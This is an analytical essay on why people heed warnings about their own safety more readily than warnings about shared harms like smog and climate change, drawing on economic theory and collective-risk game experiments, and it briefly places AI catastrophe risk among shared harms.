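# Warnings About Personal Harm and Warnings About Shared Harm: Which Are Heeded, and Where AI Catastrophe Risk Belongs

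## The two kinds of warning and the claim made about them

Some public warnings, such as the advice to wear a seatbelt or to lay babies on their backs to sleep, lower the risk to the person who follows them or to someone in the same home. Others concern harm spread over many people, such as air pollution, and a person who follows the advice stays about as exposed as before. One claim about these two kinds of warning is that people heed warnings about their own safety more readily, that warnings about shared harm get results mainly through laws, agencies, firms and treaties, and that warnings of a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are about shared harm.

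Smog alerts can contain both kinds of warning. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality declared an Ozone Action Day in the Austin area for Friday, 29 May 2026. Ground-level ozone forms when sunlight acts on exhaust gases and petrol vapour, and it worsens asthma and other lung diseases. Travis County's *Ozone Action Day Forecast* advised residents to stay indoors, walk rather than run, and move outdoor activities to the early morning to protect "yourself and your loved ones". Under a separate heading, it asked them to take public transit or share a car, stop idling their engines, refuel after 6 pm, and avoid using petrol-powered mowers.

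A resident who stays indoors breathes less ozone that afternoon, but leaving the car at home barely reduces how much they breathe, because the ozone over Austin comes from the traffic and vapours of a whole region. Everyone, including the car's owner, benefits from the missing car, but too little to notice.

Austin's alert is typical. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Air quality alert issued due to ozone for Tuesday, June 9* (2026) has lists headed "Take precautions" and "Pollution reduction tips". In its alert for 14 July, the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (2026) told children, older people and people with breathing problems to limit outdoor activity, and encouraged residents and businesses to "voluntarily" drive less and turn down the air conditioning. *Smoggy with a Chance of Altruism* (Noonan, 2014) reports an e-mail survey of American forecasting agencies,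 44 of which replied, covering 81 regions. In roughly half of those regions, alerts advised people both to avoid exposure and to cut emissions; in a fifth they advised only avoiding exposure, and in another fifth only cutting emissions.

### Terms

Staying indoors on a smoggy day is *self-protection*, action that lowers one's own exposure to a hazard without reducing the hazard. Driving less is *abatement*, action that reduces the hazard for everyone. A *personal-harm warning* gives advice that mainly lowers the risk to the person who follows it or to their household. A *collective-harm warning* is about harm spread over many people, and one person who follows it hardly changes their own risk. The labels describe the advice, not the hazard. Travis County, for example, issued both kinds of warning about the same gas on the same day.

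An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Pollution is the textbook case. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that a polluter weighs the direct costs and profit of production but leaves out what the smoke does to the family living near the smokestack. Viscusi makes the same point about households in *Using Economics to Fuel Responsible Energy Consumption Decisions*. A monthly utility bill shows a family how much energy it used and what it owes, and a family that overspends has to cut back, but no bill arrives for the harm to the environment. Viscusi names bottle deposits as a rare exception because they attach a small charge to the harm.

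*Free riding* means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which members of a group may have an incentive to free ride: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing probably burdens a member more than it benefits that member, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. All three hold for a driver in Austin. How clean the air is depends mainly on whether the other drivers stay off the road, and one parked car makes little difference. The driver does better by driving whatever the others do, but when enough people reason this way, they all breathe worse air than they would have chosen together.

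The number of people involved matters a great deal. The encyclopedia quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand owners would each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Hume's two neighbours, unlike the thousand owners, are *pivotal actors*, people whose single decision noticeably changes the size of a shared risk or benefit.

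A *collective institution* is a body or rule that can bind or coordinate many actors, such as a law, a regulator, a court, an industry agreement or a treaty. It can change the driver's calculation by penalizing or charging for driving, or by giving each driver some assurance that the others will comply. When the Colorado Air Pollution Control Division declares an Action Day for ozone, fine particles or carbon monoxide, the announcement combines a mandatory rule limiting indoor burning to approved devices, a request for voluntary cuts in driving, and advice on how people can protect their own health.

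*AI catastrophe risk* is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

### Who bears the harm, and whose action can reduce it

Discussions of risk often merge these two questions because in the simplest cases they have the same answer. In a car, for example, the person who would go through the windscreen is also the person who can fasten the belt. But the answers can differ. A child in a smoky room bears a harm that is personal in the ordinary sense, yet can do nothing about it except leave. At a chemical plant, a single operator may control a danger to a whole town.

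So a warning about a hazard that threatens the listener is not necessarily a personal-harm warning. The driver in Austin, for example, breathes the smog too. A threat to all of humanity threatens each person, but a warning about it counts as a collective-harm warning if the listener's own precautions do not change the listener's risk.

The answer to the second question also depends on which agents are being considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives climate change as an example. Among nations that persist over centuries, it is a free-rider problem, because all of them end up worse off than if all had limited their emissions. Among individuals it is not, because the old and rich who burn the fuel pass most of the harm to the young and the future poor, and so would not have been better off under mutual restraint. The same hazard can therefore look different to a citizen, a company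 and a state.

Counting the household as part of the person is a choice that needs defending. Strictly speaking, a parent who lays a baby on its front imposes the risk on someone else. But the parent would suffer the loss, cares about the baby roughly as much as anything else, and can substantially change the baby's risk by acting alone. In these respects the parent is much more like the seatbelt wearer than the commuter. This choice means that the first claim is about how people respond to a risk that is close to them and that they can control, rather than about selfishness in a narrow sense.

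Many hazards cause both personal and shared harm. Someone who avoids catching an infection also avoids passing it on. Drunk driving endangers the driver, the passengers and strangers. Tobacco smoke harms the smoker's household at home and people from other households in a bar. In such cases, a change in behaviour alone cannot show whether people were protecting themselves or others.

Self-protection can also increase or reduce the shared harm. Noonan gives the example of a cyclist who hears the alert and drives instead, breathing less ozone but producing more of it. In *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*, Shogren and Crocker (1991) show that, in theory, people who don't cooperate protect themselves too much when doing so shifts the harm onto others, and too little when it filters or dilutes the harm. Their use of "self-protection"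 is broader than the definition above because it includes measures that weaken the harm as well as those that avoid it.

| Hazard | Who bears the harm | Whose action can reduce it | Kind of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant death during sleep | The baby and its family | The baby's carers | Personal-harm (household) |
| Injury from riding without a seatbelt | Mainly the person unbelted | That person | Personal-harm |
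| Infectious disease | The patient and the people the patient infects | Each person in part, all of them together far more | Mixed |
| Drink-driving | The driver, passengers and strangers | The driver | Mixed |
| Second-hand smoke | People near the smoker | The smoker, or whoever sets the rules for the room | Mixed |
| Ozone smog | Everyone outdoors, above all children and people with lung disease | Each person for exposure; many drivers and firms together for the ozone itself | One of each |
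| Climate change | People worldwide, later generations most | States, firms and very many emitters together | Collective-harm |
| AI catastrophe risk | Potentially everyone | In dispute | Collective-harm, if the third claim below is right |

### The three claims, and what would count against them

The first claim is that personal-harm warnings change individual behaviour more readily than collective-harm warnings. The claim would be weaker if people responded as strongly to requests to protect strangers as to advice about their own health, when both take about the same effort. A long record of most people ignoring personal-harm warnings until a law compelled them to act would also weaken it, but less directly, because comparable collective-harm warnings might have done even worse.

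The second claim is that collective-harm warnings reduce harm mainly through collective institutions. It would count against this claim if uncoordinated private choices greatly reduced some shared harm before any rule or agreement existed. It would also count against it if institutions repeatedly heard such warnings and did nothing, since that would suggest the warnings seldom work at all. If personal-harm warnings need laws and firms just as often, the claim could be true and still not distinguish the two kinds of warning. Cause and effect also need care, because private action and public rules affect each other. For example, customers who give up a product can make it easier for a legislature to ban it.

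The third claim places AI catastrophe risk with the collective harms. It would be false for ordinary people if a person could substantially lower their own risk by some private precaution. For the companies and governments that build or regulate AI, the test is whether one of them could greatly reduce the danger by its own decision and gain more than it lost by doing so. Such an actor would resemble Hume's neighbour with the meadow, and its self-interest might be enough to make it act.

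### Four measures of success

A warning can succeed or fail at four things: changing what people believe, changing what individuals do, changing policy, and reducing harm. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

Belief covers more than knowing the facts. Viscusi distinguishes three effects that information may have. People may learn of a private saving they had missed, such as the lower running cost of an efficient appliance. They may learn of environmental effects they would have cared about had they known. Or they may come to care more than they did. A smog alert could teach drivers that exhaust causes ozone without making them more concerned about other people's lungs.

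For warnings about individual behaviour, the number of people who comply can be a misleading measure of success. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, divide a product's users into those who would be better off stopping and those who would be better off continuing, and judge a warning by whether the first group stops and the second continues. By this standard, a larger response is not always better. A warning about mercury in some types of seafood does damage when it leads a person to give up fish altogether and lose the benefit of its fatty acids. Shared harm complicates the standard, because a well-informed driver may judge his own costs and benefits correctly, decide to drive, and still add more smog than the city as a whole would accept.

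Policy here includes the decisions of firms as well as governments. The US Food and Drug Administration ruled in 2003 that nutrition labels must state the amount of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Robinson and colleagues point out that such a label gives manufacturers a reason to change their recipes, because a company that removes the fat can now get credit for it and take customers from its rivals. Shoppers who never read labels then eat less trans fat too. The label warned of a personal harm, but the route to safety ran partly through companies, so the second claim cannot rest on the assumption that only shared harms are avoided that way.

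The last measure, a fall in harm, matters most, and planners sometimes assume it in advance. Noonan recounts that Georgia's air-quality plan for Atlanta projected that voluntary ozone programmes, including the alerts, would provide at least 3 percent of the emission cuts the city needed. Harm can also fall without any change in belief or deliberate behaviour, as when a rule on exhaust pipes cleans the air for people who have never heard of ozone.

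### Differences in cost, ease and visibility

The main problem in comparing warnings is that the hazards differ in more than who bears the harm. Turning a baby onto its back is free and takes a second, while giving up the car in a sprawling city may add an hour each way. If parents comply and commuters do not, the reason may be self-interest or the extra hour. Noonan found that some park users in Atlanta responded to smog alerts, but households' driving showed no clear fall. His possible explanations include travellers having little freedom to change their plans at short notice, and the alerts reaching too few people or making too little impression.

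Warnings about personal harm are not always easier to heed than warnings about shared harm. Quitting smoking protects the smoker but is very hard to do. The benefit of heeding a warning is also easier to notice in some cases than in others. A person who stays indoors on a smoggy day can feel the difference in their chest, but nobody can see the ozone avoided by leaving a car parked.

The two kinds of warning also differ in how far off the harm is. Viscusi cites evidence that consumers choosing appliances discount future energy savings at more than 30 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar of benefit fifty years away is worth about two millionths of a dollar today. Delay therefore weakens a warning about climate change, as free riding does, and comparing it with a seatbelt warning cannot separate the two effects.

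The best comparisons hold these factors constant or reverse them. Travis County's list contains such a pair. Filling up after 6 pm is almost no trouble for a driver, while keeping a child home from a soccer match means the family gives up its afternoon plans. If residents skipped the match but still bought petrol at noon, the inconvenience of the advice could not explain the difference.

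## Economic theory: when it pays one person to heed a warning

Refuelling after 6 pm and missing a soccer match differ both in how much trouble they are and in who benefits. A simple inequality keeps these two things apart. It pays a person to follow a warning's advice if

r × L + w × G + s > c

Here r is how much following the advice lowers the person's own risk, and L is what the harm would cost them, so r × L is their own expected gain. G is the expected gain to everyone else. The weight w is how much the person values a dollar of other people's gain relative to a dollar of their own. It is 0 for someone who ignores other people and 1 for someone who counts them equally. The term s is the value to the person of any approval they earn or blame they avoid. The cost c includes money, time and inconvenience. People act on what they believe these quantities to be, so a warning can work by changing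 those beliefs.

A personal-harm warning works mainly on r × L, which can be large enough to change behaviour by itself. Viscusi and Gayer (2002) report in *Safety at Any Price?* that American workers in jobs of average risk earn about $600 extra a year for facing an additional 1-in-10,000 annual chance of dying at work. That implies an L of about $6 million. A worker with these preferences who learns of a hidden danger of the same size should give up as much as $600 a year to avoid it, even if they care only about themselves.

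The warning has to contain news, however. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, describes how a rational person would revise a belief about a risk:

p′ = (γp + ξq) / (γ + ξ)

The person starts with an estimate p, hears a warning that puts the risk at q, and ends up with p′, an average of the two weighted by how much information lies behind the old belief (γ) and the warning (ξ). The estimate barely changes if the person doesn't trust the source, because ξ is then close to zero. It doesn't change at all if q equals p, because the warning only repeats what the person already thought. Viscusi's example is Buckle Up for Safety, an American seatbelt campaign that reminded people of a known danger and had a very disappointing effect on seatbelt use. So a warning may change nothing even when heeding it would bring a large personal benefit.

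With a collective-harm warning, r is almost zero. News that the hazard is worse than people thought raises L, but r times L stays close to zero. So the warning has to work through people's concern for others or through social reward.

### The arithmetic of smog

In a hypothetical city of 5 million people, smog costs each person $20 a day, or $100 million in total. The city's 2 million drivers cause the smog in equal shares, and a day without the car costs each driver $8.

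Each car does $50 of damage a day. A driver who leaves the car at home prevents that damage, but only a five-millionth of the benefit, or $0.00001, goes to the driver, and the rest goes to other people. The driver's own benefit would have to be 800,000 times larger for a purely selfish driver to give up the $8 that driving is worth. If there is no social reward, a driver stays off the road only when w × $50 is more than $8, where w is the weight the driver puts on benefits to others, so w must be more than 0.16.

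If a health study then convinces everyone that smog does twice as much harm as they thought, the driver's own gain from not driving rises to $0.00002, which is still negligible. But the gain to others rises to $100, so a weight of 0.08 is now enough. Drivers whose weight lies between 0.08 and 0.16 will now choose not to drive, and the rest will do as before.

The study does change whether residents of the same city protect themselves. Suppose cancelling an evening run halves a resident's exposure for the day and costs $15 in lost enjoyment. The study raises the estimated saving from cancelling from $10 to $20, which makes it worthwhile. A selfish resident who reads the study therefore cancels the run but drives to work as usual.

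| In the invented city | Smog believed to cost $100 million a day | Smog believed to cost $200 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's loss | $20 | $40 |
| Own gain from cancelling the run (cost $15) | $10 | $20 |
| Own gain from not driving (cost $8) | $0.00001 | $0.00002 |
| Others' gain from one driver not driving | $50 | $100 |
| Weight on others needed to give up driving | 0.16 | 0.08 |
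| Driver's net gain from a rule binding all drivers | $12 | $32 |

The last row shows the effect of a rule that keeps every driver off the road on smoggy days. Each driver loses $8 but avoids $20 in harm from smog, and so is $12 better off. A driver who ignored the request can rationally vote for this rule. Obeying the request costs a driver $8 and saves that driver a thousandth of a cent, but under the rule each driver saves $20 for the same $8 because the other 1,999,999 drivers stop too.

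A warning can change that vote. A driver who believes that smog costs them only $5 a day should oppose the rule, because it would leave them $3 worse off. If a warning persuades them that smog costs them $20 a day, they should support the rule. Without the rule, they drive whichever figure they believe. In this model, a warning about shared harm strongly affects how selfish people vote but has almost no effect on whether they drive. This is the main theoretical reason to expect such warnings to work through laws.

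The vote is unanimous only because the example treats all drivers alike. A night-shift nurse who would lose $60 by going a day without her car would vote against the ban. She would prefer a charge of $50 a day, equal to the damage her car does, because she could pay it and drive. Under the charge, drivers who would lose only $8 would stay off the road. Viscusi adds in a discussion of energy prices that a charge works even on people who give too little weight to the distant future, because they pay it now.

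### Olson on large groups and Samuelson on public goods

Social scientists once commonly assumed that groups act on their shared interests much as individuals act on their own. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this doesn't follow for large groups. Even if every member would gain from a common effort, rational, self-interested members will not contribute unless someone compels them or rewards each contributor separately. He assumed that the members agreed completely about what they wanted and how to get it. A warning can at most produce complete agreement about a danger, so Olson's argument implies that even a warning everyone believed would not be enough to make a large group of such people act.

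His test for whether one member will act alone compares two fractions:

F > C / V

F is the member's share of the group's total gain, C is the cost of acting and V is the total gain. This is the heeding condition with w and s set to zero. In the invented city, C / V is $8 / $50, or 0.16, and a driver's share is 0.0000002. If the same $50 of damage fell on only six people, including the driver, a driver who stopped would save $8.33, which is more than the $8 cost, and so would have a selfish reason to stop. With seven people the saving would be $7.14, and nobody would stop. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, describes the same decline for identical members, where one who acts alone receives a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million.

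However, members are seldom identical. In Olson's example of a campaign for lower property taxes, the owner of vast estates has much more to gain than the owner of a cottage. The estate owner may find it worthwhile to pay for the campaign alone, and the cottage owners then get the tax cut for free. Even a very large group can therefore have a pivotal actor, if that actor's stake is large enough.

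Even a member who does act will usually stop too soon. In the 1950s the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much a community should provide of a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. The community should provide more until the benefits of one more unit, added up over everybody, equal the cost of that unit. In the smoggy city, parking one more car brings total benefits of $50 at a cost of $8, so more cars should come off the road. But each driver counts only their own benefit, one of the 5 million in that total. Olson derives essentially the same condition for a group and shows that members acting separately fall short of it, because each stops when their own share of the extra gain no longer covers the extra cost.

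Samuelson also worried about how to find out what the benefits were. People have a reason to understate how much they value something if they expect a bill based on their answer. If a city charged drivers according to what they said clean air was worth to them, some would probably give very low figures.

Olson's remedy for large groups is compulsion or *selective incentives*, his term for rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Governments compel contributions through taxes, and some labour unions make membership a condition of employment. American farm organizations have deducted dues from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives.

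But somebody has to set up these arrangements, and that effort is itself a public good. A driver who gives $20 to a campaign for the driving rule gets the same rule as a driver who gives nothing. Olson observes that no major country has most of its consumers in organizations that work mainly for consumers, and that the unemployed are not organized anywhere. Once the rule is on the ballot, voting for it takes no more effort than voting against it, but getting it onto the ballot is harder. Olson's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that voluntary restraint will reduce a widely shared harm, but it does not show that a law will follow when restraint fails.

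### Altruism, cooperation and thresholds

Few people are as selfish as the driver in the example, but Olson thought this made little difference in a large group. He argued that a farmer who put other farmers' interests above his own would still not cut his production to raise the price of their crop, since nobody would notice the effect. He compared such a sacrifice to fighting a flood with a pail.

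The smog arithmetic contradicts this. Nobody notices a gain of $0.00001, but 5 million such gains add up to $50. If harm rises in proportion to exhaust, the gains are real, and a driver who gives up $8 to produce them is behaving rationally. Olson is more convincing when he says that an unselfish person would look for a place where their help has a visible effect. Someone with $8 to spare for strangers may well find a better use for it than cleaner air.

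People may also enjoy doing their part regardless of what it achieves, a motive that economists call *warm glow*. It belongs with s in the heeding condition because it comes from the act itself. Altruism and warm glow lead to different predictions. If a warning doubles the believed harm from smog, an altruist has twice as much reason to stop driving, but someone who acts for the warm glow has no more reason than before. Olson allowed that guilt and self-esteem could work as selective incentives. He declined to use them in his explanations, partly because nobody can be certain why a person acted, so the theory might become untestable. Warm glow raises the same problem, because an economist who can assume as much of it as the data require can explain any behaviour.

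Other people are *conditional cooperators*, who do their share if they expect others to do theirs. For them, w or s rises with the number of people taking part, so the same town can settle into either restraint or neglect. News about their neighbours may then influence them more than news about the hazard, and complaining about how few people comply could reduce compliance further.

Viscusi gives the example of ice hockey players, who were reluctant to wear helmets because a helmet looked like a sign of weakness. Once a rule put helmets on enough of them, others would choose to wear one too. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but in a strict prisoner's dilemma each player would still want to take the helmet off after everyone else had put one on. The hockey players needed a rule to get started and needed it less afterwards. A helmet mainly protects its wearer, so this is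 also a case where a warning about personal harm was not enough and a collective institution had to help.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Her own work on shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems showed that users can often restrain themselves for long periods under rules they write and enforce themselves. Farmers on one irrigation channel can see who takes too much water and can shame or fine the offender. In the heeding condition, this makes s large and adds a penalty for ignoring the rules. Olson had said from the start that his conclusion did not fully apply to small groups, so he and Ostrom disagree less than one might think from the name "zero contribution thesis". Ostrom's communities also fit the claim that shared harms need collective institutions, if these include institutions that no government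 created.

Two million drivers are mostly strangers to one another. Olson argued that social pressure depends on people meeting face to face, and that it works in a large group mainly when the group is made up of many small ones, such as local branches. He thought mass media might create similar pressure, but only if somebody paid for a continuous campaign. On this view, an appeal to drive less is more likely to work if it comes through workplaces or congregations than if it appears on a motorway sign.

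A threshold can make one person's choice decisive. Suppose the invented city's smog does no harm up to a certain number of cars and the full $100 million of harm above it. If the other drivers had already reached that limit, one more driver could prevent all the harm by staying at home. But a driver who has no idea how many others will be on the road has only about a 1-in-2-million chance of being in that position. The city's expected gain from that driver staying at home is therefore $50, and the driver's own share is $0.00001, both the same as before. A threshold changes the calculation only for someone with good reason to think they are at it. A selfish driver, who would save $20 if the harm were prevented, would need at least a 40 percent chance of preventing it before giving up $8. No ordinary commuter has such a chance, though the owner of one of a region's two power stations might.

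### What information can correct

Economists who study warnings mostly recommend them for risks that fall on the person who reads them. Viscusi explains why with a model of someone deciding whether to buy a dangerous product. The buyer believes that the chance of an accident is p, but the true chance is p\*. An accident also costs other people an amount g. Write U(p) for the satisfaction that the buyer expects from the product when the risk is p, and X for the satisfaction of going without it. The buyer makes the purchase if

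U(p) > X

but society as a whole gains from it only if

U(p\*) − p\* × g > X

Accurate information replaces p with p\*, which corrects any mistake about the buyer's own risk. Even a well-informed buyer leaves the externality, p\* × g, out of the decision. A tax or penalty of the right size can make the buyer account for it.

The effect of a warning also depends on whether the people at risk have a contract with whoever creates the danger. A company has to pay more to attract workers to a job they know is dangerous, so warning them raises its costs. A family downwind of a factory has no contract with it, so warning them about the smoke doesn't raise the factory's costs unless they sue or persuade a regulator to act.

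Warnings have a further advantage when people use a product in private, because no inspector can watch how a household applies its pesticide. Magat and Viscusi's *Informational Approaches to Regulation* studies labels for pesticides and hazardous household chemicals, home energy audits, and labels about food risks. In each case, much of the benefit of good advice goes to the household that receives it.

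The economists' boundary is less sharp in practice. Financial pressure on firms also reduces personal risks. Viscusi reports that the incentives in the American workers' compensation system reduce deaths at work by about a third. Penalties also have limits for shared harms, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to take care if it may be unable to pay for a very large loss. Compulsory insurance can help, depending on how closely premiums follow a company's record.

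Viscusi has argued for using information to combat climate change. He points out that taxes and standards provoke political resistance, as when Americans objected to a petrol tax of 5 cents a gallon under President Clinton. He proposes clearer energy bills as one measure among many and doesn't claim that changes in household consumption would be enough. His argument is strongest where saving energy also saves the household money, and in those cases r × L already favours following the advice.

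### Information about other people's efforts

Information can also affect voluntary action by changing what people expect from one another. *Information and Collective Risk Reduction* (Shogren, 1990) examines a group whose members can each pay into a common programme against some loss. Shogren starts from the premise that private precautions are sometimes inadequate. After Chernobyl, for example, people took iodine tablets, but most other protection was too expensive or complicated for individuals to arrange, so they needed collective relief.

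In Shogren's model, group members are uncertain how much other people's payments will protect them. A villager may not know, for example, whether sandbags at the far end of the river will keep water out of his own house. "Good news" raises the average estimate of this protection, and "sharper" news makes the estimate more certain. Neither kind of news concerns the size of the hazard.

When the programme reduces the severity of the loss, more certain and more encouraging news about it leads people to contribute less, under fairly ordinary assumptions about risk aversion and how damage falls as spending rises. For example, a villager who learns that his neighbours' sandbags also protect him carries fewer of his own. Less certain and less encouraging news leads people to contribute more. When the programme reduces the probability of the loss, the effect can go either way. If people are indifferent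 to monetary risk but dislike uncertainty about what their payments achieve, more certain and more encouraging news leads them to pay more. If they also dislike monetary risk, the effect depends on which aversion is stronger. A public agency would therefore have to know a great deal about its audience to predict whether an honest announcement would raise or lower contributions.

The model applies to a narrower range of cases than its title suggests. People in it contribute only if a dollar paid in lowers their own expected loss by more than a dollar, a condition Shogren notes for severity. Villagers on a flood plain may meet that condition, but the smog driver gets back a thousandth of a cent for $8 and would contribute nothing, whatever the news about the neighbours. Shogren's result therefore applies to small groups, where voluntary action has some chance of working and a well-meant announcement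 could weaken it.

### How much people care about strangers

Theory alone doesn't show that personal-harm warnings change behaviour more readily, because that depends on how w varies across the population and on what the advice costs. If giving up the car cost 50 cents instead of $8, a weight of 0.01 would be enough, and perhaps most drivers would comply. Theory firmly predicts that a shared-harm warning will fail only when the advice is expensive to follow and few people give strangers much weight. The mathematics doesn't determine whether a typical driver's weight is 0.001 or 0.3.

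Viscusi cites an analysis of more than 14,000 Europeans in which people aged 65 and over were 5 to 9 percent less likely than other age groups to be willing to pay more for petrol to protect the environment, after allowing for income, education and other differences. He infers from this that private benefit matters more than altruism to older people, because they will see less of the improvement. The gap could also reflect when they were born and what they grew up with, which a single survey cannot separate from age.

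In the same survey, people who knew more about global environmental problems were more willing to accept higher petrol prices. Viscusi suggests that information may have made them care more about the environment, but notes that people who already cared may have sought it out. The smog example offers a third explanation. A petrol tax raises the price for every driver, so a selfish person who learns that the harm is greater than they thought has a reason to support the tax even if w does not change.

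Everyday behaviour rarely shows how much people care about others, because a driver who takes the bus may care about strangers, enjoy the approval of colleagues or dislike traffic. In laboratory games, researchers can set r × L, G and c themselves and hide each player's choice from the others, so what people give up is better evidence of how much they care.

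## Controlled experiments: shared-risk games and messages about self or others

Economists and psychologists study responses to shared risk with two main kinds of experiment. In one, members of a small group lose real money unless enough of them give some up first. In the other, researchers recommend an action, such as washing hands, and vary only whether the message mentions the reader's own health or other people's.

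### A game with a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced a game that many later experiments have copied. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, then sees what the others put in. If the account holds at least €120 after the tenth round, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, they risk losing all their remaining money. The probability of that loss is 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and the players know it from the start. Players never get their contributions back. If all six give €2 a round, they reach the target exactly and each keeps €20.

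A selfish player has a reason to give only if the risk is high and the others give too. For each level of risk, the table shows what a player can expect to keep if nobody gives, what they keep if everyone gives €20, and how many of the ten groups at that level reached the target.

| Chance of losing the rest | Expected money if nobody gives | Money if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
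|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |

Even at 90 percent, whether a player gains by giving depends on what the other five give. If they give nothing, the player's €40 cannot reach the €120 target, so the player does best to give nothing too. If they give €100, adding €20 reaches the target and leaves the player with €20, compared with an expected €4 from giving nothing. If they give at least €120, the player does best to keep the whole €40.

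More generally, if the chance of loss is p and the group needs a player's contribution of g euros, paying it is worthwhile as long as

40 − g > (1 − p) × 40

which means that g must be less than 40p. The most that a selfish player would pay to save the group is therefore just under €36 at 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 10 percent. The players need not share the burden equally. At 90 percent, three of them could give €34 each, a fourth €18 and the other two nothing, and none of the six could gain by changing their mind alone.

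The three levels of risk resemble warnings of different severity, and players gave more when the risk was higher. The groups collected about €73 on average at 10 percent, €92 at 50 percent and €118 at 90 percent. But they didn't respond as selfish players would. At 10 percent, players gave about €12 each, although they would have been better off giving nothing. At 90 percent, half the groups fell short of the target, even though reaching it would have left everyone much richer. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that narrowly missing the target is the worst possible result, because players lose what they gave and then probably the rest too.

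Waiting to see what others do makes a group more likely to fall just short of the target. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated a population in which strategies spread if they earned more money. At high risk, the dominant strategy was to give nothing in the first half of the game and a full fair share in the second. The successful groups in the original experiment also caught up in the last rounds. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) found in a related model that waiting was the better strategy only when players knew when the loss would strike and could eliminate the risk by then. If losses could recur or come at an unknown time, players who gave early did better.

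Success rates vary a lot between experiments. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90 percent version with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73, and every group reached the target. The groups gave more than their fair share in the early rounds and stopped once they had secured the €120. Unlike the original players, the visitors were members of the general public, knew that the money in the account would pay for planting trees nearby, and played on the weekend in December 2015 when governments adopted the Paris climate agreement. These differences might explain the higher success rate. So the 2008 result of five groups in ten is not a general estimate of how often people cooperate when the danger is great.

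In about half of the Barcelona games, players started with unequal sums, from €20 to €60. The poorest gave about 71 percent of their money and the richest about 47 percent. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, found a similar pattern among 240 people playing online in groups of two richer and two poorer members. Before the game, the researchers asked each player what rich and poor members ought to give in total. The contributions that players called fair would have missed the target, even though every player had just had to work out the average contribution needed to reach it. People may therefore accept a warning and intend to do their fair share, but still do too little together.

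### Group size and communication

In a shared-risk game with six players, each player's choice often comes close to deciding the outcome. The game is more like the situation of Hume's two neighbours than that of two million drivers, so the effect of adding players matters for any comparison with pollution.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 351 students in Kunming, China, who played in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Each student started with 40 units of money and faced a 50 percent chance of losing whatever they had left if their group invested less than a target amount. The target grew with group size, so a fair share was always 20 units. In roughly half of the groups, members could also communicate, but only by answering up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds and then seeing how the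 majority had answered. The questions included whether they expected to reach the target and whether they wanted the group to invest more.

| Players in the group | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A little over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

The larger groups did worse, although each member had as much to lose as before and no larger share to contribute. Each member was less likely to decide the outcome alone and had more people to rely on. Each condition had only eight groups of 11, so the difference between 10 and 20 percent is about one group. The general pattern is better supported, because Wang and colleagues found nearly the same success rates when they repeated the experiment with 126 people in northern China and 112 people from 33 countries.

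Communication helped mainly by stopping people from giving up. In most groups, investment fell behind schedule early on. Without communication the shortfall usually kept growing, but players who saw that most of their group was still hopeful or wanted to invest more kept paying in. Those who seldom gave changed little. The messages contained no new facts about the hazard, and at 50 percent risk a selfish player could expect to do no better under full cooperation than under none. So the improvement probably came from conditional cooperators, who learned that others were willing to contribute too. It is hard to say how far this would apply to a city, because the players saw the exact sum still missing after every round, and drivers never get a comparable figure for smog.

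### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

People facing a real shared hazard are rarely told what target they must meet to prevent it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared two kinds of uncertainty that a warning may leave, one about how bad the catastrophe will be and the other about how much people must do to prevent it.

In one experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group didn't buy enough chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

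When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, a fair share was 15, which cost €6. If all the others bought 15, a student who bought fewer would make everyone, including himself, lose €15. Keeping the promise was therefore in each student's interest, and the others could see that. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the threshold was still 150 but the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it.

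Next, Barrett and Dannenberg made the threshold a random number between 100 and 200. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, the buyer gets €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs €1, while the ten members together get €2. The students face the smog driver's problem on a much smaller scale, because the group would do best to buy all 200 chips but no selfish student would buy an expensive one.

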